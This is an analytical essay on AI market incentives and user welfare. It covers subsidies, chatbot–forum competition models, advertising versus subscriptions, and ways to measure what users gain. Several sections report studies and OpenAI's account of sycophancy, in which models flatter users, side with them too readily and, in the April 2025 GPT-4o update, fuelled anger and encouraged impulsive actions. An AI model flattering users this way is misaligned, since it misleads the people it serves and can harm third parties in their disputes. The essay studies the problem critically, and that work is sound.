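The US Federal Trade Commission also promotes quality competition by acting against exaggerated claims. For example, it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". By the reasoning of Qian and colleagues, this kind of policy is the safest for consumers, because it helps them however much computing costs.

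Governments commonly subsidize computing for AI companies. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30% of a company's computing costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to 50%. In Britain, companies backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can receive up to a million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The United States supports exports instead. The International Trade Administration invited groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, models and applications for foreign markets, and the law firm Baker Botts lists priority access to federal credit among the benefits for those selected. This support makes it cheaper to build or sell a model, but it doesn't depend on how much the model adds to what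 users already have.

The European Commission is running a contest to develop a European model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. Although the contest resembles a prize, it rewards a plan rather than a result, because the organisers choose one proposal before anyone trains the model. The size requirement is also a poor guide to what users need.

Britain's Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme comes closer to a purchase commitment. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, the government sets problems for companies to solve and can become an early customer for the AI capabilities they develop. The government has opened the first competitions, whose aims include shorter hospital waiting lists and better cyber security. The scheme is worth up to £100 million over its lifetime. Only start-ups and other small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK can take part, so the scheme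 gives the largest providers no direct reason to change what they build.

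## What if users' own choices are a poor guide to their welfare?

Market shares, Arena's rankings and many of the payment rules described above treat users' choices or ratings as evidence of what is good for them. This evidence can be misleading in two ways. A choice that is best for each person today may leave everyone with worse options later, and people may prefer an answer that serves them worse. Collecting more votes, or making them harder to game, solves neither problem.

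### When a chatbot empties a forum

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Chatbots learned from those answers and then drew people away from the site. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models this as a contest between one chatbot and one forum over a series of rounds.

In each round, the provider decides whether to pay to retrain the chatbot on fresh data. The chatbot's answers lose value with every round since the last training. The forum loses value as people leave, because fewer are left to answer questions. If a share p of users choose the chatbot, then in that round

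user welfare = p × C(k) + (1 − p) × F(p)

provider's profit = p × r − running cost − training cost if it retrains

where C(k) is the chatbot's value k rounds after training, F(p) is the forum's value, and r is the revenue from having every user. Users compare the values from the round before and choose by a version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

In the paper's main example, the chatbot is worth 3 when freshly trained, and its value halves with each further round. The forum is worth 1 − p, which is 1 if everyone uses it and 0 if nobody does. Revenue from all users is 1 per round, running the chatbot costs 0.6, and each training costs 0.504. Everyone starts with the chatbot. The following totals over 20 rounds are based on these numbers.

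| Provider's choice | User welfare | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 20.0 | – |
| Train only in the first round | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| Train when most profitable (seven times) | 29.6 | 0.9 |
| Train in every round | 57.2 | −3.0 |

A chatbot that is never retrained leaves users worse off than no chatbot would. But the provider would lose money by never retraining it, and the most profitable retraining schedule leaves users better off than the forum alone would.

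The provider's interest no longer protects users if users respond sharply to differences between the services. With the same values, suppose users always choose whichever service was better in the last round. Everyone uses the chatbot, so the forum is worth nothing. Even an outdated chatbot is better, so the provider has no reason to retrain. Users get a total of 6 over 20 rounds, compared with 20 from the forum alone. From the third round on, they would all gain by returning to the forum together, but nobody gains by returning alone. Their choices show only that the chatbot is better than an empty forum.

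Taitler and Ben-Porat named this result after Braess's paradox, the 1968 finding that adding a road can slow traffic. They also prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Here, the price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare under the provider's most profitable schedule. In the example with sharp responses, retraining in every round would give users a welfare of 60 instead of 6, a ratio of 10. Over 200 rounds, the ratio would be 100.

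In the model, retraining always restores the chatbot to full quality, even if nobody has posted on the forum for years. This assumption makes chatbots look better than the scenario being modeled suggests they would.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator could require the provider to retrain often enough. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that it knows how the values change, how users choose and when the provider retrains, but not how many people use the chatbot. It can still calculate how the chatbot's share would develop after a training round if nobody used it at the start, and if everybody did. The true share always lies between the two. Combining them gives a lowest and a highest possible figure for welfare in each round, which the regulator adds up over the longest gap between training rounds:

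- If the lowest possible total is at least what the forum alone would have provided, the chatbot benefits users.
- If even the highest possible total is less than that, the chatbot harms them.

The first test is too strict to be very useful. The lowest figure for a round with training is always zero, because it combines an unused chatbot with an empty forum. In the main example, no schedule can pass the test, not even training in every round.

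In the example, the second test detects harm if the provider goes eight rounds or more without retraining. The test proves only that users lose during that gap, although the theorem states that the whole schedule harms them. A provider that trained in each of the first 13 rounds and then stopped would fail the test, yet its users would get about 41 over the 20 rounds, twice what the forum alone would give them.

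A survey of how many people use the chatbot would make both tests more accurate. In the main example, even a rough survey would be enough, because after about three rounds the chatbot's share hardly depends on where it started. In another of the paper's examples, users respond much more sharply, and the chatbot loses everyone if its share starts at 70% or less and wins everyone if it starts at 80% or more. If the starting share is between those figures, a small survey error could reverse the forecast.

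### When saying less helps users

*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) adds a link from the forum to the chatbot's quality. The chatbot starts with no information about a new topic, such as a new programming language, and learns only from questions that people take to the forum. The forum's quality is now fixed. In each round, the provider chooses what share of its users to answer, and the rest go to the forum.

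In their example, the forum's answers are worth 0.5 and the chatbot's are worth 1 − exp(−0.3D), where D is the amount of forum data so far. Each round increases D by the share of users who went to the forum. The table compares a chatbot that always answers with one that stays silent for the first four of ten rounds. Revenue counts for 10% less in each successive round.

| | Always answers | Silent for four rounds |
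|---|---|---|
| Value of chatbot's answers in round 5 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Value of chatbot's answers in round 10 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Total user welfare | 5.73 | 6.20 |
| Revenue, if it grows with the square of the chatbot's share | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Revenue, if it is proportional to the share | 3.26 | 2.76 |

Silence raises welfare by 8% because it stops users from choosing poor answers by mistake early on and gives the chatbot more to learn from. The 5% rise in revenue depends on the paper's assumption that doubling the number of users quadruples revenue. The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows that revenue would fall by 15% if each user were worth the same. A provider paid by usage might therefore need some pressure to stay silent. In other markets that fit the model, silence can nearly double welfare, but it can also raise revenue at users' expense.

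Taitler and Ben-Porat therefore consider a regulator that makes the chatbot answer fewer users in a single round. The effect depends on a threshold,

threshold = forum's value − 1.28/s

where s measures how sharply users respond to differences. If the chatbot's value is below the threshold, answering less raises welfare in that round. The extra data then improves the chatbot in every later round, which attracts more users. That helps them once its value is above the threshold, but until then it draws more people to a service that is still much worse than the forum. The intervention is sure not to lower total welfare if the provider also commits to answering nobody until its chatbot has passed the threshold.

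In the example, s is 10 and the threshold is about 0.37. A chatbot that always answers is worth 0.26 in round 2 and 0.44 in round 3, so staying silent in round 2 would certainly help.

The theory assumes a single provider. If there were several, users turned away by one chatbot could go to another instead of the forum. The provider that declined to answer would lose customers, and its rivals would benefit equally from any new forum data. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that providers might then all keep answering, even though they would all gain from the data. Providers can also pay for data directly, as OpenAI did through a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. Neither paper estimates its model from real usage, so they show that this kind of harm is possible but don't measure how common it is.

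### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Choices can also mislead when nothing changes over time. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The top comment on each post said they had. On average, the models' answers contradicted that verdict 51% of the time.

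The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and saw an AI answer that either took that person's side or didn't. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. The table shows how average ratings from people with the flattering AI differed from the others'.

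| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

A leaderboard based on these ratings would rank the flattering model higher. It would also miss any harm to the other person in the dispute, who doesn't give a rating.

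The experiments don't show that people would have been better off without AI advice. The second experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without one, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people too hard on themselves. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the study measured intentions rather than apologies.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without a chatbot and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

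The ordinary chatbot favored the user's initial view, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet people who used it after leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn from the information in an answer and allow for the flattery they have come to expect.

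Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. First answers from 102 other models were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot's, with no upward trend over time. If users like some flattery but dislike a lot of it, competition may keep models about as sycophantic as they are now instead of making them steadily more so.

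The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons in different settings. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval in personal disputes, where people care about being in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with both no advice and stronger flattery, mostly in decisions where people's pride was less at stake.

In a third study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A single choice reflects both comfort and usefulness, and people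 may knowingly trade some of one for the other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the harm in relying on quick approval when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

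The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the company's release process didn't test for it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the update on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

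This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, it is a clear case of a provider following users' approval and soon regretting the result. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

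The episode also shows that providers can have reasons to correct such a mistake. The update drew public criticism, and OpenAI withdrew it within days without a regulator's order. But flattery this obvious is easier to notice than a slight bias toward pleasing the user in each answer.

### Advertising or subscription?

A provider's source of income affects how much it gains from keeping users satisfied over time. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a provider that decides, for each query from a non-paying user, whether to include an advertisement. Ads earn money immediately but make the user more likely to leave. Good experiences without ads make the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The provider earns most by showing an ad only if

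ad revenue × chance that the user reads the answer ≥ β × future revenue lost by showing the ad

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period's revenue. Suppose an ad earns 2 cents if the user reads the answer, the chance of that is 80%, and showing it reduces expected future revenue by 2 cents. If β is 0.95, the ad brings in 1.6 cents and costs 1.9, so the provider leaves it out. It would include an ad that earned 3 cents.

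In simulations with 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads on every answer brought in more money early on but left the provider with fewer users and subscribers. Stronger competition also favours leaving out ads, because fewer people then read answers with ads. This result partly depends on the assumption that the long-term advantage of leaving out ads doesn't shrink as rivals improve.

Zhang and colleagues also ask when the most profitable choice is best for welfare, which here includes the provider's profit. Let U be the most that a user can gain or lose on one query, and let S be the same limit for one period of a subscription. The two choices are sure to agree if

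difference in long-run revenue between the two options > 2U + (2β/(1 − β)) × the larger of U and S

The paper concludes that the most profitable choice can differ from the best one for users only when the provider is nearly indifferent, but "nearly indifferent" here can include large differences in revenue. If β is 0.95 and both limits are 1 cent, the theorem guarantees that the choices match only when the difference in revenue is more than 40 cents per query. Few ads are worth that much, though the chance of winning a subscriber might be. If the difference is smaller, the most profitable choice may still be the best one.

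Many providers combine ads and subscriptions. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, report that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August 2026. In their model, a single provider chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each plan. Ads can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But when the provider offers plans with no ads, some ads and many ads, it makes the middle plans worse than they would be without advertising. Subscribers to the ad-free plan then have a less attractive alternative, so the provider can charge them more for the same service.

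As a result, some people who see the most ads gain, while people on the middle and ad-free plans lose. A limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than either a ban or no limit, since some ad revenue still pays for quality. Sales figures wouldn't reveal the loss, because a purchase of the ad-free plan shows only that it is better than the other plans, which the provider may have made worse on purpose.

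### The case for trusting users

Anyone who overrides users' choices has to judge what is good for them, and that judgement can be wrong too. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their results, and 82.3% expected AI advice to push people's decisions further apart, but it brought them closer together. A regulator that relied on those predictions might have restricted a service that was improving people's decisions.

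The standard of comparison is also open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues took their human answers from Reddit and professional advice columnists. They note that these answers probably reflect American norms, and they don't claim to define how a model should behave. The benchmark weights based on workers' wishes raise the same question of whose preferences should count.

The comfort users get from flattery also has value. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who blame its constant approval for isolating people from their friends, and others who say the same approval improved their mental health. A rule against flattery would do some harm to the second group unless it distinguished between these cases. A provider allowed to ignore what users want "for their own good" could also use that as an excuse to save money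 or promote its own products.

Finally, votes cost little to collect and cover almost every subject. A provider can learn from them within days that people find its model rude, slow or hard to follow. No other measure gives such broad information for so little money, so the practical question is which other measures to use alongside votes.

### Other ways to measure what users gain

The most direct alternative is to measure whether people do better at their tasks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, which had a correct answer, access to the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Because the comparison group had no chatbot, this figure estimates what the chatbot added, which is the kind of estimate that marginal-contribution pay requires. Asking people isn't enough, because participants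 who used the chatbot were more confident that they had made the best decision in both subjective and objective tasks, but only the objective tasks had answers against which that confidence could be checked.

Measuring outcomes works well for code that must pass tests or forecasts that can be checked against events. It is less useful for a poem or advice about a marriage. It also requires many observations. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 1,100 people in each of two groups.

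Another option is to ask users to rate the advice later, once they have seen its consequences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but neither of its two statements reports a test of whether this works. The episode offers some support, since a model that users liked in a short trial looked much worse after a few days of wide use. But a delayed rating can repeat the original error. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded not to apologise to a friend may still be pleased with the advice a month later, and the rating would leave out the friend's view.

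Return visits are easy to count, but they don't measure satisfaction. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the flattering model. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The conditions that the researchers assigned at random had no significant effect, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Either way, a provider can't assume that it helps its heaviest users most.

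Experts can judge qualities that users overlook, and they don't have to wait for results. In the GPT-4o case, their doubts were a better guide than users' approval. But they expressed a vague unease about tone and style, which gives a provider little to act on. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when user tests look good.

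Such tests can extend experts' judgement to far more answers than the experts could read. Cheng and colleagues found that a language model could reliably classify answers as approving or disapproving of what a user had done, though it was unreliable at finer distinctions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a language model's ratings of sycophancy correlated strongly with those of human assistants. An automated grader can therefore measure flattery cheaply across many models, but people still have to decide how much is too much. A leaderboard could publish that measure next to its ranking and leave the decision to its readers.
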